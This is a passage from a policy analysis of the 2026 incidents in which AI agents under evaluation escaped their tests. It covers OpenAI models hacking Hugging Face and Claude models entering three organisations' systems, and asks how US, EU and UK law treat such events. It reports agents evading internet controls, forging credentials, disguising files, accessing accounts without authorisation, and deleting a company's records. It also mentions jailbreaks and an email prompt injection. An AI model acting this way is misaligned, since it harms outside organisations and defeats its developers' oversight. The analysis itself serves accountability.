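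OpenAI released the details gradually. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune (2026) noted that neither company had given the exact date of the attack and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided reporters' questions about it. On July 28, OpenAI (2026) updated its original post to disclose that the models had also got into four accounts on other online services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. Hugging Face published its own 23-page report at about the same time.

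The next disclosure came from Anthropic, which reported on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic had found the cases by searching about 141,000 records of past tests. In August, while collecting files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, it discovered records that the search had missed. They contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It described the fourth case and the wider search in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* in September.

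Other developers and testers had similar cases. On August 4, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. In August, CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reported that Meta had confirmed an intrusion. In September, the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* reported that Google had confirmed several.

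Anthropic says it notified everyone affected by its four cases, but notice of the January intrusion came more than six months later. Hugging Face was better off because it detected the intrusion on its own.

### The Hugging Face case under the two laws

SB 53 was already in force in July. The RAISE Act was not, but its definitions are identical, so the same analysis shows what New York would have required. OpenAI easily qualifies as a large developer. Both laws cover unreleased models, because coverage depends on the computing power used for training, not on whether customers have access. The analysis of the four kinds of incident below assumes that both of OpenAI's models exceed the threshold.

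The first requires unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury. Nobody has reported an injury, and OpenAI does not describe any theft of frontier weights.

The second requires a catastrophe. The laws list autonomous cyberattacks among the dangers they cover, so the models' intrusions were the right type of event, but there is no sign that they caused anywhere near $1 billion in damage.

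The third requires a loss of control that causes death or injury. It does not apply here because nobody was hurt. Many people would say that OpenAI lost control of its models, though neither law defines "loss of control".

That leaves deception. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the legal institute LawAI examined this possibility soon after OpenAI's announcement. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), they argued that the case might satisfy some parts of the definition but probably not all of them. The parts are as follows:

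- The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer. Arnold and Llerena thought that the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task, since the public did not know whether they had tried to hide anything. OpenAI's August report makes deception easier to argue. It describes agents forging administrator credentials and disguising their own files as trusted ones. A court would still have to decide whether fooling a company's computers amounts to deceiving the company.
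- The model must be trying to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI acknowledges that the agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, so this part looks satisfied.
- The behaviour must occur outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing hacking and wanted the models to attack practice targets. It did not design the test to see whether they would escape and attack a real company, so the exception probably doesn't apply.
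- The behaviour must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest part to satisfy, because the damage was limited and most improvements in AI models increase the potential for harm to some degree.

One could reasonably dispute that last point. The laws name autonomous cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control as possible sources of catastrophe, and the models did both. OpenAI wrote that the incident implied that "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". Anyone who had doubted this should now think a catastrophe more likely. Whether the increase is "material" is a matter of judgement, and the law gives no guidance on how to measure it.

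Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A court might disagree, but it could rule only if the attorney general sued.

If Cal OES had taken the opposite view, the deadline would have depended on what OpenAI had to discover. The table gives two possibilities, with New York's deadline calculated as if the RAISE Act had already been in force.

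| What OpenAI discovered | Date | California deadline | New York deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The takeover of its internal server | July 5 | July 20 | July 8 |
| The connection with Hugging Face | July 20 | August 4 | July 23 |

OpenAI's public announcement on July 21 came before both deadlines in the second row. Under New York's deadline in the first row, OpenAI would have had to report the server takeover three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, the takeover had no outside victim, so OpenAI would have had an even stronger argument that it was not a critical safety incident.

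No report of these intrusions to any state office is publicly known. In its account of its response, OpenAI mentions Hugging Face, the maker of the software its agents exploited, and outside investigators, but no government body. It might still have told Cal OES voluntarily without the public knowing, since such a report would be confidential. California's first annual summary may not show whether it did, because Cal OES has to make the summary anonymous.

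Anthropic's four cases fit the definition even less well. Anthropic reported that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. A misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet, so the models did not have to bypass a control to reach it. Yet in one case Claude downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted some of the company's records. SB 53 does not require a developer to report such an incident unless it contributes to a far larger disaster.

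### The case for wider reports and powers to investigate

Arnold and Llerena argue that the laws get the order of events wrong. Officials need reports to find out whether a model was deceptive or has become more dangerous, but a developer doesn't have to report until it has established both. In the Hugging Face case, outsiders could not have judged either from the first announcement.

The two would base the duty on how much the government or the public could learn from an event. Developers would report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological ability, and failures of their own security. They would also report the theft of a model or a loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. State agencies could adjust the list by regulation as they learned which events matter. They could also investigate, because they often won't know what to ask until something has gone wrong.

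The record of voluntary disclosure in 2026 is better than this argument might suggest. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly a day after it found the connection with Hugging Face. Its August report answered several questions that Arnold and Llerena had raised in July, such as how the company detected the breach and whether there had been earlier warnings. Anthropic disclosed cases that outsiders might never have traced to it. But this record includes only companies that came forward, and the public would not know if another developer had found an intrusion and said nothing.

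Voluntary disclosure also leaves the timing to the company. The public did not learn until August that OpenAI had found a compromised server on July 5 and restarted its tests two days later. An official with the power to investigate could have asked in July why it was safe to restart. But a state office with few specialists might have filed the report and done nothing, so the power would have helped only with qualified staff to use it.

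Anthropic's experience shows why a single early report is not enough. On July 30 it wrote that its incidents were closer to operational failures and that Claude seemed to have believed it was in a simulation. By September it had concluded that Claude tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and had been reckless. It attributed the earlier mistake partly to its wish to disclose quickly. A report written within 72 hours would probably have given the earlier explanation, and neither state would have required Anthropic to correct it.

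A short initial notice followed by a compulsory full report would deal with this. Arnold and Llerena suggest something similar for cases in which a quick report would distract staff from containing the damage. They would reserve the fastest deadlines for the few emergencies that require the police or other authorities to act at once.

Anthropic let the research group METR investigate, giving it access to company records and allowing employees to share confidential information for an initial eight weeks. OpenAI brought in METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved. These arrangements give investigators some of the access that a public agency would need, but the company chooses its investigator and agrees to the terms, and a less cooperative company could refuse altogether.

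Someone also has to act on the reports, and Arnold and Llerena point out that the federal government usually takes the lead on national security. They criticise state laws that stop officials from sharing developers' internal risk assessments. SB 53 expressly lets California forward incident reports to federal agencies, but that provision does not mention the assessments. New York's office may forward both.

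### Over-reporting, and firms that look less hard

A broader duty could flood a small office with trivial reports. In Anthropic's search of 481 million records, a first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. A closer review of those records found only the four serious cases that Anthropic already knew about. If developers had to report every unexpected internet connection, officials would be unlikely to notice the cases that mattered.

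But legislators could write a much narrower rule that requires developers to report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's computer system or account. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face case, all four of Anthropic's cases and the handful of other accounts that OpenAI's models entered. Even a small office could read so few reports. The number would rise as companies run more agents, but the office could then use its rulemaking power to raise the threshold.

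A more serious danger is that companies will search less thoroughly for incidents. In both states, the reporting deadline depends on what the developer knows. If Anthropic had never searched its old records, it would not have learned of the January intrusion and could not have had a duty to report it. Under a broader law, a company that searches thoroughly would have more to report, and perhaps get more bad publicity, than a competitor that does not search at all.

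The current laws also add to this problem. A large developer must follow its own published safety framework or the state can fine it, and an incident report may contain evidence that the developer broke its own rules. Lawyers might then advise against a thorough search, or against putting specific promises in the framework. As with jailbreak reports, private lawsuits are probably a bigger worry than the fines.

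Arnold and Llerena would set minimum standards for the work that produces the information. They warn that if a company has to report a risk only once it has assessed it, and nobody specifies how thorough the assessment must be, the company has a reason to do it badly or skip it. The same reasoning applies to incidents. A state could make it illegal not to look for them by requiring developers to keep records of their tests and regularly search those records for signs that a model had escaped.

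They also propose letting companies combine reports and remove their names, so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. This would work well for minor events, where officials mainly need to know how common they are, but badly for a case like Hugging Face, because an investigator cannot question a company without knowing which one it is. For serious cases, a better incentive would be a lower fine for a developer that finds and promptly reports its own mistake.

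Employees provide some protection against a company that finds an incident and hides it. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against safety staff who tell the attorney general or federal authorities about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act has no equivalent. Neither law helps if the company has not looked for incidents, since its employees won't know about them either.

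On balance, the evidence favours a wider duty to report incidents, provided that developers must also look for them. The intrusions were the kind of event that California wanted to learn about. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy, and they want the state to make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. A law fails at this purpose if it produces no report when a developer's models escape and attack another company.

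OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier drafted a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. After the intrusions, Wiener said that Newsom should have accepted SB 1047 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

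California would probably have to amend its statute to widen the duty to report incidents. New York may be able to move faster, because from January its new office can consider further reporting requirements if it decides they would make AI safer and more transparent. However, a developer could challenge a regulation that went far beyond the incidents the legislature defined.

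## The European Union's powers over providers, and Britain's voluntary testing

The European Union also requires frontier AI providers to report serious incidents, but its AI Act goes much further than the laws of California and New York. EU officials can demand a model for their own tests, ask for its removal from the European market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover if it refuses. They have been able to use these powers since August 2, 2026. Britain has no such law, yet its AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's most capable models months before that date.

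### What the AI Act requires of the most capable models

The Act covers general-purpose AI models and adds duties for those with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on the model. The law presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two American states. The provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception.

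The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold but is as capable as models above it. The state laws have no equivalent provision, so a company that trains a powerful model cheaply could escape them.

Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers play the attacker;
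- assess and reduce the systemic risks it poses in the EU;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a criminal used a jailbroken model to plan a poisoning that killed five people, the provider would probably have to tell the AI Office but might not have to tell California. A jailbreak that has harmed nobody is not a serious incident under either the EU or the California law.

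These duties began to apply in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines, as Soares (2026) explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Information, access and recall

The Commission has three main powers over providers, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes as steps meant to escalate in sequence. The European Commission publishes the current wording as *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*:

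1. **Information.** The Commission can request the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance. It has to state its purpose and set a deadline.
2. **Access.** If the documents are insufficient, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or have independent experts do so. The Act's scientific panel, a group of outside specialists, can prompt an evaluation by issuing an alert.
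3. **Measures.** The Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The last two requests are compulsory, because *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The same EU limit applies to misleading answers and to breaches of the Act.

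*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026, says that officials may ask for a model's source code, its weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. Testers could therefore insist on a version without safety classifiers.

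The Commission can also tell the provider to switch off logging of what the testers do, so that the company can't learn the test questions and train its next model on them. The US framework reportedly calls for detailed access logs, to protect the model from theft. Both concerns are legitimate. Without logs, a provider would find it harder to notice a hacker using an official's account, so the Commission will need good records of its own.

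The Commission may find it difficult to appoint independent experts, because many of the people with the right skills work for organisations that test models for OpenAI or Anthropic. Before appointing an expert, it has to consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but a provider can object to one who is not independent.

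The regulation also has an emergency procedure that lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and evidence that on its face shows a breach of the Act. The Commerce Department did not have to accuse Anthropic of breaking any rule when it restricted Fable 5. In Europe, a single narrow jailbreak would probably not be enough to show a breach, since the Act requires providers to reduce risks but does not require perfect safeguards.

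A provider might challenge this emergency power in court. The AI Act authorised the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that lead to fines, and a lawyer could argue that this does not cover banning a model in the meantime. The safeguards are clearer for fines, where the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 93 is vaguer, because it lets the Commission request a recall whenever this is "necessary and appropriate".

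Staffing will limit how often the Commission uses these powers. The AI Office had more than 140 employees in the first half of 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. A team of that size can read every frontier provider's documents but probably cannot run many month-long evaluations at once.

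### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the AI Act, came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began. Its best-known effect was to delay the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, these rules will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the product.

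The amendments did not postpone the powers over frontier providers. The Commission's edition of the Act marks every amended passage, and none are in the articles on information, access, measures and fines.

The Omnibus amended Article 75 so that the AI Office alone enforces the Act for certain AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models, is an example. If a different company builds a product on an OpenAI model, a national authority normally supervises the product while the AI Office supervises the model. The change should prevent 27 national authorities from reaching different conclusions about one chatbot, but it also adds to the work of a small office.

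### The model report and outside evaluators

Article 55 does not specify how a provider should evaluate a model or how soon "without undue delay" is. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, fills in these details. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign still has to obey the Act. Regulators treat adherence to the Code as evidence of compliance, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories therefore have less paperwork than companies that prove compliance another way.

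The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to consider four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each model, signatories write a Safety and Security Model Report covering the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.

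The AI Office must have the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office believes a provider is acting in good faith, the full report may follow up to 15 business days later, provided that an interim version arrives on time. The provider does not have to wait for an answer before releasing the model, so the office could receive a report on launch day and be unable to examine the model until customers were already using it. The American arrangement is almost the reverse, since officials may have a covered model for 30 days before its release but the developer has no legal duty to show them anything.

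Providers must update the report if something seriously undermines their reasons for accepting the risk, and normally every six months for their most capable models. A universal jailbreak could require an update even if nobody has used it to cause harm, because the report relies on the safeguards working. The Amazon researchers' technique probably would not have required one, if Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same things.

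Signatories must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one the provider has already assessed or an early search finds no suitable evaluator. Providers could use the second exception as an easy excuse to avoid outside testing, though they must account for the extra uncertainty in their assessment.

After release, some outside researchers get free access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. A provider generally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, unless publishing would significantly increase the risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the Code, but their biology bounties require secrecy for much longer. The bounty terms may not conflict with the Code, because bounty participants are not necessarily among the evaluators the Code covers. But a limit of 30 business days, with an exception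 for dangerous details, would suit the bounties too.

### Deadlines for each kind of harm

The Code's deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm and runs from the day the provider learns that its model was involved.

| Harm | First report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
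| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The rules probably treat a breach as more urgent than a death because officials can still limit the damage from an attack on a power grid or from stolen weights, whereas a report on a death mainly helps to prevent another. Providers must report even when they only have good grounds to suspect that their model caused the harm.

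After its first report, the provider must send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the rules. It then has 60 days to send a final report, which must include a root-cause analysis. A provider that changed its explanation of an incident, as Anthropic did in September, would therefore have to tell the AI Office.

### Who signed the Code

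The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, had 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developers were on the list.

Meta's refusal to sign the Code gives it limited protection. The AI Office can ask Meta the same questions as it asks signatories and impose the same fines, and Meta must show by its own methods that it meets Article 55. When setting a fine, the Commission must also take into account any commitments a company has made under the Code. A company outside the Code does have more flexibility over deadlines, because it can argue about how quickly it must report an incident.

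### The model intrusions as a test of the Act

On August 24, 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, a journalist asked the Commission about the intrusions by OpenAI's agents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

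In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said without naming any company that the Commission's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

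The scientific panel also held a special meeting on October 9 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. California's emergency office had concluded in August that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet its threshold. The EU's rules are broader, because a serious cybersecurity breach counts under the Code even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI found the connection with Hugging Face on July 20, so a report under the five-day rule would have been due by July 25. OpenAI announced the incident publicly on July 21, but that does not replace a report to the AI Office.

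Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption places testing outside the Act, Constantin reported. The exemption covers research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. It does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that a test which ends in a real company's servers counts as such testing. This reading is strained, because the Act's definition concerns developers who deliberately try out a system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI meant to keep its models inside it.

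The Commission has a better argument about timing. One of the two models OpenAI was testing, GPT-5.6 Sol, had reportedly received US clearance for general release three days before the intrusion began. If OpenAI had already put it on the EU market, the exemption for pre-market testing would no longer cover it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says the incident duties last for a model's entire lifecycle, not just its deployment. The Commission would have a much weaker claim over the other model, which was never meant for release, even though an unreleased model can break into a hospital just as easily as a released one.

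### Exploited flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act

A separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, covers flaws in the ordinary software that AI providers also make. It applies to "products with digital elements", roughly any hardware or software on the EU market that connects to a device or network. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are exploiting. The Act's other main requirements, on designing secure products, apply from December 11, 2027.

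A manufacturer files each report once, on a common platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to both ENISA and the response team of the member state where the manufacturer has its main EU base. That team normally passes the report on to other countries where people use the product, but can delay doing so if spreading the details would be dangerous.

Suppose a company learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that criminals are using a flaw in its AI coding program to steal customers' passwords:

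1. It has 24 hours, until 9 a.m. on Tuesday, to send an early warning.
2. It has 72 hours from the same moment, until 9 a.m. on Thursday, to send a fuller notice describing the flaw, the attack and any steps users can take.
3. It has 14 days after a patch or other remedy becomes available to send a final report. For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notice instead.

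The company must also tell affected users. A manufacturer that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen warned that AI can create exploits in minutes or hours. If so, even a 24-hour deadline will often be too slow to stop the first attacks, though it can still help other users of the same software.

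The Act has no exemption for AI, and it clearly covers coding assistants and chatbot apps that people install. It probably also covers some hosted models, because a product includes any remote data processing that its manufacturer designed and that the product needs to work. A chatbot app, for example, cannot work without the model on the company's servers. A chatbot available only through a website is less likely to qualify, since the Act generally leaves stand-alone online services to other EU rules. The same flaw in a company's servers could therefore fall under the Act or outside it, depending on whether customers reach the model through an app.

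It is less clear whether the Act covers jailbreaks. It defines a vulnerability broadly enough that a weakness in a safety classifier might count. But attackers "actively exploit" a flaw only when they use it in a system without the owner's permission, and the typical jailbreaker is a customer who has permission to use the model but breaks the rules on what to ask. A hidden instruction in an email that makes somebody's AI agent send out private files fits the definition of active exploitation much better.

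The European law requires manufacturers to report only flaws that an attacker has already found. They may also use the common platform to report flaws that only researchers know about, but the law does not require this, as China's rule does. The platform will therefore probably hold fewer secrets worth stealing than China's database or Gold Eagle, unless voluntary reports become common.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

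The British government founded its institute in November 2023 and renamed it in 2025. The institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests models by agreement with their developers. It still cannot demand a model, fine a company or delay a release, although the Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models.

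Cooperation started slowly. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI and Meta had not yet given the institute access to models before release, although leading companies had welcomed such testing at a summit in Britain five months earlier. By the end of that year the institute had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their launch. The companies had apparently decided that skilled free testing was worth having, but they could still withdraw.

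The institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows what the institute can do with that access. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at the 32-step network attack, but 10 attempts are too few to measure its success rate precisely. The result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

A long chain of steps can also make progress look sudden. If every step were equally hard and the model had to succeed at all 32 in a row, a 30% chance of finishing would mean a success rate of about 96.3% per step. Raising that rate to 98% would lift the chance of finishing to 52%. In a real attack, a hacker can retry a step or find another way around it, but the calculation still helps explain how a newer version of Mythos could complete all of the institute's simulations only weeks or months later. The average number of completed steps is therefore a better early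 warning than the number of complete attacks.

By publishing these results, the institute moved ahead of its American counterpart, CAISI, which officials had reportedly told to stop publishing. The institute depends on Anthropic's goodwill, but in August it still reported an embarrassing finding, that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during its tests. A company less interested in safety might respond to such a report by withholding its next model.

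### European and British access to Mythos

British officials had better access than their EU counterparts in 2026. They tested Mythos Preview in the spring and Fable 5 before its launch in June, and later reported on Mythos 5. Pisonero Hernández reported that Anthropic had offered Mythos to ENISA, which mainly protects networks, but neither ENISA nor Anthropic has publicly confirmed that the agency used it. The AI Office, which supervises the models, could not compel access until August.

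American terms limited foreign access for a time. The June export controls had no known exception for allied governments, and foreign Mythos partners had to wait even after Commerce lifted the controls. The institute may have tested Mythos 5 before or after the shutdown, so its August report does not show how long British officials were without the model. It is also unclear whether the secret US framework lets a foreign government become a trusted partner for future models.

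The AI Office now has a way to study Mythos 5 without Anthropic's invitation, because Fable 5 is on sale in Europe and is the same underlying model with more safeguards. If the Commission evaluated Fable 5 and asked for its weights, or for a version without the classifiers, it could study the abilities of both.

That power could conflict with American law. If Commerce reimposed its controls, American law would forbid Anthropic to give the model to EU officials, while EU law would let the Commission fine Anthropic for refusing. The Code lets providers redact parts of a model report when national security law requires it, but the AI Act has no such exception for access to the model itself. The Commission would have to consider whether a fine was proportionate, and would probably not punish a company for obeying its own government, but without access it would have to judge the model from documents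 alone.

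## How terms set for one company could become rules for all

The promises of June 30 cover only Anthropic, unlike the European Union's rules, which cover every large provider. Those promises could spread if rivals adopt them early to avoid the same treatment, officials demand them again, companies make them an industry standard, or legislators in the United States or elsewhere write them into law. So far, only government approval of a new model's first customers has clearly spread. Congress has concentrated on other subjects, such as incident reports and when officials may shut a model down.

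### Rivals, officials and shared standards

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence that rivals comply early. OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after the Fable 5 shutdown, without a legal order. In between, the Brennan Center observed in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that developers could apparently release a model over the government's objections but knew they might face legal and financial backlash. But this is only one case, and OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree. It had worked with the Commerce Department's testers since 2024 and was publicly asking for a larger federal role in testing.

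Officials used lists of approved customers for both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in June and were still using them in mid-September. Before the June bargain, Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to chosen partners in April, and Trump's order of June 2 had provided for trusted partners. The government now supervises a precaution that Anthropic first took on its own. Officials may also have asked other developers for promises like Anthropic's on jailbreaks and computing power, but outsiders cannot check this while the White House framework remains secret.

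The spread of terms through industry standards has only begun. Amazon, Microsoft and Google helped draft Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks but did not commit to using it. In July, FAR.AI, the non-profit that Adam Gleave runs, published a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards". It consists of defences that several developers already use, so other companies are measured against what the more careful ones already do. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI suggests that governments require the standard when they buy AI models, in which case a company that ignored it would have to give up public contracts.

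Other countries have adopted similar terms, but there is little sign that they copied them from Anthropic's bargain. On November 9 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. These terms are about as vague as Anthropic's. They also resemble the European Union's AI Act and the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement, which both predate the June commitments.

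### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI proposed its own general rule in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), more than a week before the Fable 5 shutdown. The blueprint has three parts: a national framework based on state safety laws, a stronger CAISI, and a plan to make society more resilient to dangerous AI. OpenAI calls the first part "reverse federalism" because Congress would adopt what the states have already tried. Congress would then override the state laws.

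OpenAI wanted CAISI, a civilian body, to evaluate models instead of the National Security Agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, the company repeated that the federal government should lead the testing because no state can match its expertise and access. OpenAI would apply the rules only to the few well-funded laboratories that develop the most capable systems, and would exempt start-ups and researchers working far from the frontier.

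The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* criticises the blueprint for listing obligations without stating what each one depends on, even though they have to come in a certain order. CAISI, for example, would need enough testers and some independence before Congress could sensibly make a national system rely on it. By November its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, so moving the work from the NSA to CAISI would put civilians in charge without protecting them from political pressure.

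A national rule modelled on laws OpenAI already has to obey would add little to its burden and would spare it stricter rules in future. But the company asked California in August to strengthen the state's law, so avoiding regulation was probably not its only aim.

### Three bills in Congress

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. On July 23, they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. That same day, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The table draws on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* for the June draft and on the introduced texts of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

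| Subject | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government access before release | Voluntary testing programme | None; licensed private verifiers examine the largest developers | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours to the police if there is such a risk | 15 days |
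| Power to stop a model | None among the provisions the Forum describes | Commerce secretary, for an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Homeland Security secretary, after a "covered incident" |
| Appeal against a stop | Not applicable | Hearing at Commerce, then a federal court | Petition to the secretary within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days |
| State law | Blocks laws that specifically regulate model development, for three years | Blocks state duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, with no end date | Mostly unaffected |

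None of the three would require a developer to show officials a model before release or to tell them about a harmless jailbreak. Those are the two most distinctive promises Anthropic made in June, so Congress has not been writing the company's agreement into law. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors took much more from California and New York, including the threshold of 10^26 computing operations and most of the definition of a catastrophe. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal did propose compulsory government testing before release, in a 2025 bill written well before the Fable 5 dispute. Their bill, which Biometric Update described in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would put the Energy Department in charge.

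The FRONTIER Act would close the main gap in the state laws on incidents by requiring developers to report any loss of control over a model, or any theft of its weights, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, although this bill doesn't define loss of control either. In Congressman Jay Obernolte's announcement, a co-sponsor cited the incident as a reason for the bill. The incident helped the sponsors argue for the rule, but it didn't give them the idea, because the June draft had already dropped the requirement of actual harm.

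Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the bill's clause restricting state law. State attorneys general could still receive the federal reports and sue under the federal act. However, the clause would stop states from requiring reports about a "material failure of a safety mitigation", which would include many serious jailbreaks. The bill does not require such reports either, so this would leave a nationwide gap that no state could fill.

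### How each bill would stop a model

The FRONTIER Act's power to stop a model looks like a response to the Fable 5 order. Obernolte and Trahan probably added it after June 12, because the Future of Privacy Forum's detailed account of their earlier draft describes nothing like it. It would work as follows:

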